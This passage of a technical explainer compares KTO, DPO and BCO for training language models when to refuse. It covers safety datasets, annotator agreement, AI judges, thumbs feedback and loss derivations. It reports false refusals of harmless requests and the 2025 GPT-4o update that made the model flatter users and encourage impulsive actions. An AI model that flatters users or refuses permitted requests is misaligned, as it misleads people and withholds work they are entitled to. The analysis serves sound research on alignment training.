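*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) uses KTO's value function and reference point as part of a method for training models to write code. Liu and colleagues examined a broader limitation of KTO, which normally learns from a fixed set of responses written by other models or people. On a version of Llama-3 8B that could already follow instructions, they compared this with online training, where the policy writes new responses and a reward model scores them. Across KTO, DPO and the popular RL method GRPO, the online versions won 1.3 to 1.6 times as often against a stronger model.

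Liu and colleagues closed the gap without new responses by making two changes. They regularly updated the reference model to match a recent version of the policy, and they limited how far the probability of any single token could differ between the two models. The limit substitutes for the weighting function that KTO had left out. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, but this makes training less stable because no frozen copy anchors the log-ratio. The changes also did not make up for poor data, as models did significantly worse when they trained on the quarter of the responses that were least likely under the original model. Refusals in an unfamiliar style could fall into that quarter, but the experiments covered only instruction-following and mathematics.

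## What has to be collected for each kind of training?

The KTO experiments mostly reused public datasets of general preferences. A developer who wants to teach refusal needs more specific data, with examples of a model both complying with and refusing requests like the threatening letter and the noise complaint.

| Example | Binary label | Role in a preference pair |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of the threatening letter | Desirable | Preferred response to a harmful prompt |
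| The threatening letter | Undesirable | Rejected response to a harmful prompt |
| The letter about noise | Desirable | Preferred response to a harmless prompt |
| Refusal of the letter about noise | Undesirable | Rejected response to a harmless prompt |

A pair on the harmful prompt covers both refusing and writing the threatening letter but includes no harmless request, so a DPO dataset needs pairs on both harmful and harmless prompts to cover all four kinds of example. KTO can use any of the four alone. A developer who finds 500 false refusals in a chat log can add them directly to a KTO dataset as undesirable responses, but to use them for DPO, someone must first supply a good answer to each of the 500 prompts.

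Two public datasets from Peking University mainly cover the upper half of the table. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) took the prompts for *BeaverTails* from questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) had language models write most of the prompts for *PKU-SafeRLHF*, with instructions to make them harmful. Anyone using these datasets has to find the harmless prompts elsewhere.

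Whether a refusal is desirable depends on the prompt, so someone has to judge the prompt as well as the response. Annotators for BeaverTails mark a response as safe if the question and answer together pose no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. By that standard, refusing to write the noise complaint is safe. If a developer added harmless prompts and used "safe" to mean "desirable", KTO would train the model to favour false refusals.

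### One record in each format

| | Preference pair, for DPO | Binary label, for KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Write a letter threatening my neighbour with violence. | Write a firm letter to my neighbour about noise at night. |
| Response | Chosen: "I won't write a threat, but I can help you write a firm letter." Rejected: the threatening letter | "I can't help with that." |
| Judgement | The chosen response is better | False (undesirable) |

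Some datasets support both formats. In one PKU-SafeRLHF record, a user facing a lawsuit asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One response suggests paying through an intermediary, and the other warns that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer. Annotators marked the first unsafe, with moderate harm, and the second safe, and they ranked the second as more harmless. A developer could turn this record into one ranked pair for DPO or two labeled examples for KTO.

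A ranking also needs a criterion. Annotators for both datasets rank responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and the two orders can conflict. The BeaverTails guidelines tell annotators to ignore law and morality when they rank helpfulness, so a detailed plan for a crime ranks above a vague one. Training with DPO on that order would teach the model to comply with harmful requests. The harmlessness order, however, doesn't reward a useful answer to a harmless request. DPO takes a single order for each pair, so the developer has to choose one of the two or ask annotators for an overall judgement.

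PKU-SafeRLHF also includes overall judgements, and Ji and colleagues used both kinds to train three Alpaca models with reinforcement learning. Models trained on separate rankings beat their starting versions on harmlessness in 86.5% to 94.0% of comparisons, while models trained on overall judgements did so in 86.1% to 88.6%. The training algorithm also differed between the two groups, so the separate rankings may not explain all of the difference in results.

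### The labour behind a record

DPO needs two responses to each prompt that differ in a useful way. For each PKU-SafeRLHF pair, the developers generated one response and then ten more. They kept the three least similar to the first, filtered out garbled text and picked one of those left at random. This process is automated and inexpensive, but it doesn't guarantee that one response is a refusal and the other a harmful answer.

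The BeaverTails figures give a sense of how often that happens by chance. In the larger release, 55.36% of the labels were "unsafe". If the responses to a prompt are independent, and each is unsafe with probability p, the chance that two of them include one safe and one unsafe response is 2p(1 − p). At the overall rate this is

$$2 \times 0.5536 \times 0.4464 \approx 0.49$$

This is an upper limit because prompts that nearly always get the same kind of response lower the average. A model that gives harmful answers to 5% of harmful prompts would produce a mixed pair at most 9.5% of the time.

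For the remaining prompts, someone has to supply the missing response. If the model complied with a harmful request, the missing response is a refusal, which a person, another model or the same model could write. The experience described in the Index report suggests using the same model. If the model refused, the missing response is a harmful answer, which a well-trained model may not provide. The Peking University teams avoided this problem by using Alpaca models, which comply with many harmful requests. But a modern model might rarely write like an Alpaca model, so training on those rejected responses could teach it to avoid mistakes it wouldn't make anyway.

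KTO can take each response as it comes, and its λ weights can compensate for an uneven mix of good and bad examples.

Annotators read about as much to label two responses good or bad as to rank them. BeaverTails prompts average about 14 words and the responses in its first release about 61, so an annotator reads about 136 words to rank two responses to the same prompt. Labelling them takes the same amount of reading if they appear together, or about 150 words if the annotator has to read the prompt twice. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe binary feedback as cheaper and faster to collect than preferences. Since the amount of reading is similar, most of the saving probably comes from not needing a second response, or from using feedback that already exists.

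A binary label can also require more than one judgement. Each BeaverTails label combines judgements on 14 categories of harm, and in the larger release different people annotated each response an average of 3.34 times. PKU-SafeRLHF has 19 categories and three levels of severity. If the developer has already sorted the prompts into harmful and harmless, the labels for refusal training could simply record whether the model refused.

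### How well annotators agree

In BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues report 81.68% agreement among annotators on labels for whether a response was safe, compared with 62.39% on helpfulness rankings and 60.91% on harmlessness rankings.

Given the shares of safe and unsafe responses, annotators would agree on about 51% of the labels by chance. If the ranking figures count pairs of responses, chance agreement on the rankings would be 50%. Agreement on the labels was therefore about 63% of the way from chance to perfect, compared with about 25% for the helpfulness rankings and 22% for the harmlessness rankings.

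This gap probably overstates the difficulty of ranking for refusal training. Many BeaverTails comparisons involve two safe responses or two unsafe ones, where the guidelines ask annotators to consider details such as neutrality, legal risk and ambiguous wording. People should find it much easier to rank a refusal above a threatening letter. The guidelines also require annotators to put every safe response above every unsafe one, which should have raised agreement on harmlessness. Agreement was still only 61%, which suggests that annotators agreed very little on the closer comparisons or often started from different safety labels.

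The BeaverTails rankings also depended on the labels. At first, annotators judged safety and ranked the responses in one step. They disagreed with the researchers about what counts as a harmless response to a harmful prompt, and about topics such as gun control. The researchers rejected every batch in the first two weeks. They had to discard much of the ranking data, because a ranking meant little if the safety judgement behind it was wrong.

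The team then split the work into two stages, with annotators deciding on each of the 14 categories separately before ranking. Agreement in quality checks rose by about 15%, and over two months it climbed from 60–70% to 88–92%. Ji and colleagues credit much of the improvement to replacing broad standards with a series of yes-or-no questions. For safety data of this kind, good rankings may require good labels first, in which case ranked pairs take more work to collect than labels alone.

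For PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4 suggested labels and the annotators refined them. Agreement between any two of GPT-4, crowdworkers, quality checkers, a project manager and researchers ranged from 82.3% to 88.2%. The figures do not separate labels from rankings, and the crowdworkers' agreement with GPT-4 is hard to interpret because they had seen its suggestions.

Annotators who agree under one set of rules can still produce labels that conflict with another set. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a check of BeaverTails labels against a different safety policy. Most of the labels that changed did so because the policy had different categories, or because BeaverTails labels apply to the question and answer together, while in many other datasets a harmful question counts as unsafe in itself. A smaller share involved answers that opened with a disclaimer and then gave harmful instructions.

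Rankings may stay valid more often than labels when a policy changes. A stricter policy could change a borderline answer's label from desirable to undesirable, but a clear refusal would probably still rank above detailed instructions for a crime. A developer who expects the policy to change might therefore have reason to collect pairs despite the lower agreement.

### AI judges

Language models can now label refusals cheaply. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to decide whether a chatbot's first response was a refusal, at a cost of about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. The BeaverTails annotators earned an estimated average of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour. At one minute per response, 1,000 labels would cost between $117 and $152 in wages.

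OpenAI's content filter rejected some of the conversations, so Kireyev used WildGuard, an open safety classifier, to label those. When both models labelled the same response, they agreed 89% of the time. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, since two judges who each labelled a random 10% of responses as refusals would agree 82% of the time.

Some responses can be classified by keywords, without an AI judge. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) uses keywords for clear cases, such as a short response containing "can't help" or a long one with no refusal phrases, and an AI judge for mixed cases. In one mixed case, the chatbot declined to write a mocking tweet and offered to write a respectful one instead, which the judge classified as a refusal.

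These methods detect refusals, which is easier than detecting harm, as the disagreements between Al Hasan and Biswas's two judges showed. An AI judge can therefore do most of the labelling for harmless prompts, where refusals are undesirable. For harmful prompts, it also has to distinguish harmful answers from safe alternatives when the model doesn't refuse.

AI judges seem to rate the quality of refusals more leniently than people do. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) distinguishes ethical refusals, which cite safety or moral concerns, from technical ones, which cite a limitation such as a lack of current data. AI judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than users did, but there was no such gap for technical refusals.

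This leniency could help with the threatening letter, where refusing is the right response. With the noise complaint, it could lead a judge to prefer a false refusal in a pair or label it desirable. Pasch's result concerns ethical refusals in general, so it doesn't show how lenient the judges are towards false ones. It also doesn't show whether AI judges are more reliable when they label single responses or when they compare two. Testing that would require the same judge to do both on the same refusals.

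### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down

A chatbot with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collects binary labels from its users at almost no cost. Each click comes with a prompt and a response, so the log is already close to KTO's format. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* that thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels may come from different prompts, such as writing tasks for thumbs-up and coding tasks for thumbs-down. Refusals raise a more basic problem, because a user who asks for a threatening letter may give a correct refusal a thumbs-down for not providing the letter.

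Votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare responses from two models, suggest how strong this effect could be. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analyses nearly 50,000 comparisons. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and trained a classifier on them to label the rest.

| Type of response | Win rate overall | Win rate against a normal response |
|---|---|---|
| Normal response | 36% | – |
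| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

The win rate for normal responses is below 50% because users can also declare a tie. Ethical refusals did better when the prompt was highly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content, and when the refusal was detailed and relevant to the request. Even so, a developer who used DPO to train a model directly on these votes would mostly teach it not to refuse. Users voted between two responses instead of giving one a thumbs up or down, but there is little reason to expect users who dislike a refusal in a comparison to like it on its own.

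Part of the penalty may be deserved, since some of the refusals were presumably false. But users' ratings may not separate false refusals from justified ones well. In a user study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that the way a model responded accounted for 21.9% of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness, while the user's intent accounted for 0.04%. The requests touched on safety concerns, so participants might have reacted differently to the refusal of an ordinary request, such as one about a noise complaint.

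In an experiment described in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were more satisfied with hallucinations (answers the model had made up) than with refusals. When refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. The model refused because it was unable to answer, which Pasch would class as a technical refusal, so the experiment is weak evidence about refusals on safety grounds. But it does suggest that users would give more thumbs-ups to explained refusals than to curt ones.

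Platforms can also infer feedback from what users do next, but that has its own problems. Kireyev compared near-identical prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and counted how often the user sent another message. The analysis produced 13 reasonably precise estimates, each for one model on one set of conversations. In seven, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

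One of those six, for GPT-3.5 Turbo, was positive but not statistically significant. Kireyev attributes it to persistent users who retried the refused request. If a platform counted every further message as approval, it would count each retry as approval of the refusal the user was trying to get around.

One failure at OpenAI involved thumbs data, though not refusals. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal in reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

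The thumbs data was probably not the only cause. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI found that the model's memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI still considers thumbs data useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, in a comment quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

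The same pressure could plausibly weaken refusals, since refusing is one way of not giving users what they want. OpenAI's post doesn't report whether the update changed refusal rates. The company's tests before release would not have helped much in detecting a gradual change like this, because they relied partly on the reactions of a small group of users, who liked the new model.

Thumbs logs could be most useful for finding false refusals, which BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF largely lack. A developer could first sort the prompts into harmless and harmful. When a refusal got a thumbs-down, the developer would keep it as an undesirable example if the request was harmless, and ignore the thumbs-down if the request was harmful. Sorting is the least reliable step, since experts disputed many of the "harmless" labels in Neuwinger and colleagues' study, although those prompts were probably harder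 to judge than most.

### Splitting pairs into labels

Much of the available data consists of pairs, so developers who want to use KTO often split each pair into one desirable and one undesirable response, as Ethayarajh and colleagues did. This works when a refusal is preferred to a harmful answer, but not when both responses are good or both are bad.

In an example from the PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines, a user asks how to harm people with sulfuric acid. One response refuses, explains the danger and describes first aid for a burn. The other is just "Sorry, I can't help you." The guidelines rank the first response higher because it gives more information. If a developer splits this pair in the usual way, KTO receives the short refusal with an undesirable label, even though it correctly refuses a dangerous request.

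The opposite mistake is also possible. In another PKU-SafeRLHF record, a user asks how to break into a government database, and both responses recommend deceptive emails. The annotators marked both as unsafe with severe harm, but still had to rank one as less harmful. The usual split would label that response desirable.

| Pair on a harmful prompt | Labels from the ranking | Labels from judging each response |
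|---|---|---|
| Refusal over harmful answer | Desirable, undesirable | Desirable, undesirable |
| Explained refusal over curt refusal | Desirable, undesirable | Both desirable |
| Less harmful advice over more harmful advice | Desirable, undesirable | Both undesirable |

These cases could be common. By the earlier calculation, at most about 49% of random BeaverTails pairs would contain one safe and one unsafe response, so at least 51% would contain two safe or two unsafe responses. Splitting each of those pairs gives one response a label that contradicts its safety label, so at least a quarter of all the resulting labels would contradict the safety labels.

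By the same reasoning, the preferred response would be unsafe in at least 31% of pairs. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) reports an actual share of 45% in BeaverTails. That is plausible, but the paper also reports that 55% of responses are harmless, whereas the dataset's developers report about 45% safe and 55% unsafe. The paper may have swapped the two figures, so its 45% is not very reliable.

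The wrong labels matter more for KTO than for DPO. Both methods make the curt refusal less likely, but DPO only requires the explained refusal to become more likely relative to it. KTO with the split labels keeps lowering the curt refusal's probability to bring its reward below the reference point. Since "I can't help you" suits almost any harmful request, this could weaken refusals well beyond the original prompt.

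If a dataset has safety labels as well as rankings, as both Peking University datasets do, the simplest solution for harmful prompts is to use the labels and ignore the rankings. Both refusals of the acid request then count as desirable. This loses the information that one is better but avoids teaching the model that the other is bad.

As a compromise, responses can be scored and the scores converted to labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest marking responses above some threshold as desirable and those below it as undesirable, with more weight on the extremes. A curt refusal that scored slightly above the threshold would then count as desirable, but with a small weight. The labels depend heavily on the threshold. In one experiment, Jung and colleagues counted a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down, which would mark most curt refusals as bad.

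A statistical correction is also possible when nobody can relabel the data. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, trained models to imitate one user's writing by treating that user's texts as desirable and other people's as undesirable. The other texts also had qualities that the user would want, such as a clear summary of the topic, and ordinary training penalised those too. The researchers estimated the overlap as a fraction α and corrected the loss on the undesirable examples:

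$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\max\big(0,\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{other}} - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{user}}\big)$$

Here 𝓛_other is the average loss when other people's texts count as undesirable, and 𝓛_user is the average loss when the user's own texts do. Subtracting a fraction of 𝓛_user removes, on average, the penalty on qualities that the two sets of texts have in common.

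In a refusal dataset, α would be roughly the share of responses labelled bad that are actually good. The method outperformed ordinary KTO on writing tasks such as headlines and reviews, but Ma and colleagues did not test it on safety. It assumes that the mislabelled responses resemble the ones correctly labelled good. Curt refusals differ systematically from explained ones, so the correction would probably remove only part of the error.

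## Do single labels carry the same information as ranked pairs?

If an annotator labels one response to a prompt good and another bad, the two labels imply a ranking. But a ranking alone doesn't show whether either response is good, since both may be good or both bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a version of this point, showing that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the rankings unchanged but changes the value KTO assigns to each response, if the reference point stays fixed. Labels lose information too, since two good labels don't show which response is better.

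Labeling the refusal good and the threatening letter bad gives all the information in a ranked pair. It is less clear whether a model can learn the ranking when the labels are given separately and often belong to different prompts. Jung and colleagues worked on this problem and proposed Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), the closest alternative to KTO for binary labels.

### Why sorting responses also ranks them

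BCO treats the policy as a classifier that sorts responses into good and bad. The classifier's score for a response is its reward r̂, which is β times the log-ratio, as in DPO. It takes σ(r̂) as the probability that the response is good, and its loss is the negative log of the probability it gives to the correct label. For a good response and a bad response to the same prompt, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} = -\log\sigma(\hat r_w) - \log\sigma(-\hat r_l)$$

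Jung and colleagues prove that this is always larger than the DPO loss on the same two responses. The proof takes only a few lines. Since −log σ(t) equals log(1 + e^(−t)), the classifier's loss is the log of a product:

$$(1+e^{-\hat r_w})(1+e^{\hat r_l}) = 1 + e^{-(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)} + e^{-\hat r_w} + e^{\hat r_l}$$

The log of the first two terms on the right is the DPO loss. The other two terms are always positive, so the classifier's loss is larger. The same holds for the average over any set of pairs.

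In the earlier example, the refusal had a log-ratio of +2 and the threatening letter had a log-ratio of −3. With β at 0.1, their rewards are 0.2 and −0.3. The classifier's loss is 0.598 + 0.554, or about 1.152, and the DPO loss is about 0.474.

If training drives the classifier's loss to zero, the DPO loss must therefore go to zero too. But the guarantee is weak at realistic values. A classifier loss of 1.152 guarantees only that the DPO loss is below 1.152, and the DPO loss was already 0.693 before training. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that minimising an upper bound doesn't always minimise the quantity it bounds.

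The classifier's loss still pushes a desirable refusal with strength 0.998 when its log-ratio is −60. Rare and mislabelled refusals therefore keep their influence on training, unlike under KTO.

### Moving the threshold

The classifier's loss has a fixed threshold at zero. Suppose both responses become much less likely, with log-ratios of −10 and −15 and rewards of −1.0 and −1.5. The DPO loss is still 0.474, but the classifier's loss rises to 1.515 because the refusal's reward is now below the threshold.

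BCO subtracts a shift δ from both rewards before it computes the loss. The proof still holds because δ cancels in the difference between the rewards. The extra terms are smallest when δ is halfway between the two rewards, which is −1.25 here. The rewards then become 0.25 and −0.25, and the loss falls to 1.152.

The loss was also about 1.152 when the refusal was at +2 and the letter at −3. With the best shift for each pair, it becomes

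$$2\log\left(1+e^{-(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)/2}\right)$$

which depends only on the gap between the rewards. A perfectly shifted classifier would therefore be as blind as DPO to a fall shared by both responses.

In practice, BCO uses one shift, δ, for all prompts. It sets δ halfway between the average reward of the good responses and that of the bad ones, using a moving average over training steps to keep it steady. Suppose the good and bad responses have rewards of −1.0 and −1.5 for the threatening request, and 0.2 and −0.3 for the noise complaint. The best shifts would be −1.25 and −0.05, but BCO would use −0.65 for both, giving each pair a loss of 1.239 instead of 1.152. So BCO still penalises one prompt's responses for falling relative to those of other prompts, but it doesn't penalise a fall that affects the whole dataset.

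Jung and colleagues argue that KTO's reference point, z0, is flawed because it can't go below zero. The average log-ratio of the reference model's own responses is minus a KL divergence, so it becomes negative as soon as the policy changes. A threshold that stays at zero pulls the policy back towards the reference model. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B with KTO on the Capybara dataset, z0 fell to zero early on. KTO and the unshifted classifier stayed close to the reference model, while BCO and DPO moved further away, by similar amounts.

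For refusals, this flaw could also be useful, because the floor lets KTO penalise the model when the refusal and the letter both become less likely. BCO behaves more like DPO and so loses some of that protection.

The shift can also drift when one label is much more common than the other. Ma and colleagues describe standard BCO as averaging good and bad rewards together within each batch. If good responses have an average reward of 0.2 and bad ones −0.3, the shift should be the midpoint, −0.05. With nine bad responses for every good one, the joint average is −0.25, only 0.05 above the average bad response. They solve this by keeping a separate moving average for each label and taking the midpoint. That seems worthwhile for refusal data, where the two labels will rarely be equally common.

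### When good and bad labels come from different prompts

The proof compares a good and a bad response to the same prompt. BCO then splits the loss into one average over good responses and another over bad ones, so nobody has to collect pairs. The split is valid only if the good and bad responses come from the same mix of prompts.

Refusal data can easily break this assumption. Suppose a developer labels 1,000 responses from a model that complies with most requests. On harmful prompts, 100 responses are refusals and 400 are harmful answers. On harmless prompts, 450 are helpful answers and 50 are false refusals. About 89% of the bad labels are then on responses to harmful prompts, compared with 18% of the good labels.

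A classifier can predict the labels in this file fairly well from the prompt alone. The policy can make the recorded answers more likely for harmless prompts and less likely for harmful ones while learning little about when to refuse. In the extreme case, harmful prompts have only bad labels, so the file contains no refusals for the model to copy.

The problem doesn't show in the overall balance of labels. The file has 550 good responses and 450 bad ones, a ratio of 1.22, which is within the range that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO. KTO's λ weights can correct an overall imbalance between good and bad labels, but they are the same for every prompt.

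The first version of the BCO paper, from April 2024, corrects the mismatch by reweighting prompts. A second classifier estimates, from the prompt alone, how likely a record is to have a good label. Each bad response then gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{good}\mid x)}{P(\text{bad}\mid x)}$$

If the second classifier only learned to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, the weights for the example would be as follows:

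| Record | Number | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a harmful request (good) | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmful answer (bad) | 400 | 0.25 | 100 |
| Helpful answer to a harmless request (good) | 450 | 1 | 450 |
| False refusal (bad) | 50 | 9 | 450 |

Good and bad labels now have the same total weight on each kind of prompt, so the bound on the DPO loss applies again. But the new weights also train the model much more strongly to comply with harmless requests and less strongly to avoid harmful answers. False refusals now make up 82% of the weight on bad responses, up from 11%, and each harmful answer has a quarter of its earlier weight.

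A developer could instead reweight the good responses to match the prompts behind the bad ones. Each correct refusal would get a weight of four, and each helpful answer a weight of one ninth. This satisfies the assumption equally well but emphasises harmful prompts, so the choice between the two approaches should depend on which errors the developer most wants to reduce.

Reweighting also magnifies labeling mistakes when the weights are large. If five of the 50 false refusals were really correct refusals, they would count as 45 records. And if harmful prompts have no good labels, the harmful answers get a weight of zero and drop out of training, so someone still has to supply refusals.

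In the June 2025 version of their paper, Jung and colleagues left the reweighting out of the loss and kept only the shift. Anyone who uses that version of the loss on refusal data should check the mix of labels separately for harmful and harmless prompts.

### How BCO performed

In the first version of the paper, Jung and colleagues reported that BCO performed about as well as DPO and KTO on a dataset of preference pairs. They also tested BCO on good and bad labels that came from different distributions, as refusal labels often would.

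The 2025 version used newer models. On UltraFeedback and Capybara, GPT-4o compared each model's responses with the preferred responses in the test data. KTO beat SFT but usually lost to DPO, as did the classifier without a shift. BCO matched DPO in most cases. BCO differs from the unshifted classifier only in the shift δ, so the shift seems to account for most of the improvement.

Length might explain part of it. On UltraFeedback, Llama-3.2-3B's responses averaged 333 tokens after BCO, 326 after DPO, 298 after KTO and 283 after training without the shift. GPT-4o had instructions to ignore length, but AI judges don't always do so.

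In another test, Jung and colleagues used HelpSteer2, which contains two responses per prompt, each with an absolute score for helpfulness. For DPO, they ranked the responses by score and discarded ties, which left 7,221 pairs. For KTO and BCO, they labelled only responses with the top score as good.

Only 38.65% of the responses were labelled good, and no pair could contain two good responses because ties had been removed. Both responses were therefore labelled bad in about 23% of the pairs, and the conversion discarded their rankings. BCO still beat DPO on all four models, while KTO beat DPO only on the two smaller ones. For this dataset, knowing that a response was good in absolute terms seems to have been at least as useful as the lost rankings.

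Jung and colleagues also trained two models that could already follow instructions and tested them on standard benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2, with scores corrected for response length, and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before training | 20.9 | 26.9 |
| with DPO | 26.0 | 29.5 |
| with KTO | 23.4 | 27.8 |
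| with BCO | 28.6 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training | 31.4 | 47.7 |
| with DPO | 31.0 | 47.8 |
| with KTO | 28.3 | 47.8 |
| with BCO | 30.5 | 50.6 |

On AlpacaEval 2, KTO raised the Llama model's score about half as much as DPO did. The Arena-Hard scores have a margin of error of about two points, so most of the differences there could be due to chance. None of the three methods improved Qwen's AlpacaEval 2 score.

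The settings probably put KTO at a disadvantage. All methods used the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷ in most of these tests and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the HelpSteer2 comparison of four models. The KTO paper suggests starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶. For the HelpSteer2 comparison, the BCO paper describes raising λ_U, KTO's weight on bad responses, to 1.58. Bad responses were already in the majority, so this would have made the weighted ratio of good to bad about 0.4, but the KTO researchers recommend at least 1. λ_U may be a misprint for λ_D, the weight on good responses. Raising λ_D to 1.58 would have balanced the labels almost exactly. If λ_U isn't a misprint, the test is weak evidence of how well KTO works with suitable weights.

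None of the 2025 tests measured refusal. They are reasonable evidence that labels can replace rankings for general helpfulness, and that a classifier's threshold needs to move. They are weaker evidence that BCO is better than a properly tuned KTO.

### When annotators contradict each other

The comparison so far rests on the assumption that people agree on which response is better. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that KTO has an advantage when people disagree. Their theorem covers a prompt with only two possible responses, where a share p of annotators prefers one and the rest prefer the other.

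Suppose 60% of annotators prefer refusing a borderline request and 40% prefer complying. If u is the reward for refusing minus the reward for complying, the average DPO loss is

$$-0.6\log\sigma(u) - 0.4\log\sigma(-u)$$

This is lowest when σ(u) is 0.6, so u is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. With β at 0.1, the gap in log-ratios is ten times as large, about 4.05 nats. The best policy under DPO therefore multiplies the reference model's odds of refusing by e^4.05, or about 58. If the reference model was more than 58 times as likely to comply as to refuse, the trained model will still usually comply, even though the majority preferred refusal.

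In general, the odds change by a factor of (p/(1−p)) to the power 1/β:

| Share preferring refusal | Factor with β = 0.1 | Factor with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 58 | 2.3 |
| 70% | about 4,800 | 5.4 |
| 80% | about 1 million | 16 |

So the problem is serious only when annotators are almost evenly divided or β is large. Annotators should agree on the threatening letter far more than 60% of the time, in which case DPO at the usual β can overcome almost any initial tendency to comply. Borderline requests are a more realistic concern, especially when the reference model was trained on SFT data with few refusals.

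For KTO, each ranking becomes one good label and one bad label. Refusals then have good labels 60% of the time and compliant responses 40% of the time. With both weights at 1, the average KTO loss for the two responses is

$$1 - 0.2\,\big(\sigma(u_{\text{refuse}}) - \sigma(u_{\text{comply}})\big)$$

where each u is β times the response's distance above the reference point. The loss always falls as refusal becomes more likely relative to compliance, so every training step favours the majority. The disagreement only makes the steps smaller: each push is a fifth as strong as it would be if everyone preferred refusal.

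However, the theorem compares DPO's policy at the end of ideal training with the direction of a single KTO update. DPO's first update also favours the majority. In this example, the initial gradient with respect to the log-odds of refusing is 0.01 for DPO and 0.005 for KTO, so DPO would move faster at first with the same learning rate. DPO stops after 4.05 nats, while KTO can continue, but a real KTO run has a limited number of steps and could end before refusal overtakes compliance.

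The guarantee also depends on KTO's weights. With a 60–40 split, KTO pushes both responses in the intended direction only if λ_D/λ_U is between about 0.67 and 1.5. The λ_D of 13.33 that Ethayarajh and colleagues used for an unbalanced dataset would push both responses up.

BCO falls between the two methods. If the policy can set both rewards freely, the loss is lowest when the classifier assigns the refusal a 60% chance of being good and compliance a 40% chance. The gap between the rewards is then 0.811, twice the gap under DPO, and the odds of refusing change by a factor of about 3,300. Here, minimising the upper bound on the DPO loss leads to a different policy from minimising the loss directly.

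All these figures are hard to apply directly because they assume only two possible responses. A language model can refuse in thousands of ways, and any particular long letter is very unlikely because it is long. The example makes more sense as a comparison between refusing and complying in general, but the training data contain individual responses.

Following the majority isn't always desirable either. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that it conflicts with many theories of fairness. If 60% of annotators wanted a borderline request refused, KTO could eventually refuse it every time. DPO's optimal policy would refuse it 98% of the time if β were 0.1 and the reference model refused it half the time.

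Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that DPO should work better when preferences contain little noise or contradiction, and KTO when they contain enough of both. This is plausible, but the theorem supports it only when opinions are evenly divided, and their experiments did not vary the amount of contradiction.

### Pointwise and pairwise losses

Pairwise losses, such as DPO's, depend only on the difference between two rewards, while pointwise losses, such as KTO's and BCO's, evaluate each reward separately. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared four losses of each type in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They trained every method on the same preference pairs, so the pointwise methods couldn't benefit from extra unpaired data.

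Neither KTO nor BCO was among the eight, but one of the pointwise losses, APO-Zero, is a close relative. Its loss is

$$-\sigma(\hat r_w) + \sigma(\hat r_l)$$

Apart from a constant, the APO-Zero loss is the KTO loss with equal weights and the reference point fixed at zero. Since KTO's reference point often falls to zero after SFT, APO-Zero should behave much like KTO on paired data.

For Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback, the Arena-Hard scores were:

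| Pairwise loss | Score | Pointwise loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | APO-Zero | 17.3 |
| ORPO | 20.9 | Cal-DPO | 15.2 |
| IPO | 19.1 | NCA | 15.1 |
| DPO | 19.0 | ASFT | 13.5 |

Every pairwise method beat every pointwise one. If the eight scores had been assigned to the methods at random, this would have happened one time in 70. The same separation appeared with Mistral 7B. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the two groups were much closer, and on a simple summarisation task APO-Zero had the highest score, winning 92.6% of its comparisons while DPO won 91.2%.

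This is a fairer test than those in the KTO and BCO papers, because the researchers tried at least six values of β for each method and usually several learning rates. The results also give reason not to overstate the case against KTO. APO-Zero trailed DPO by 1.7 points on Arena-Hard, within the margin of error. Its best learning rate at that size was 3 × 10⁻⁷, the lowest one tried, so a lower rate might have helped. DPO did best at 10⁻⁶ with the same β, contrary to the KTO researchers' advice that KTO needs the higher rate.

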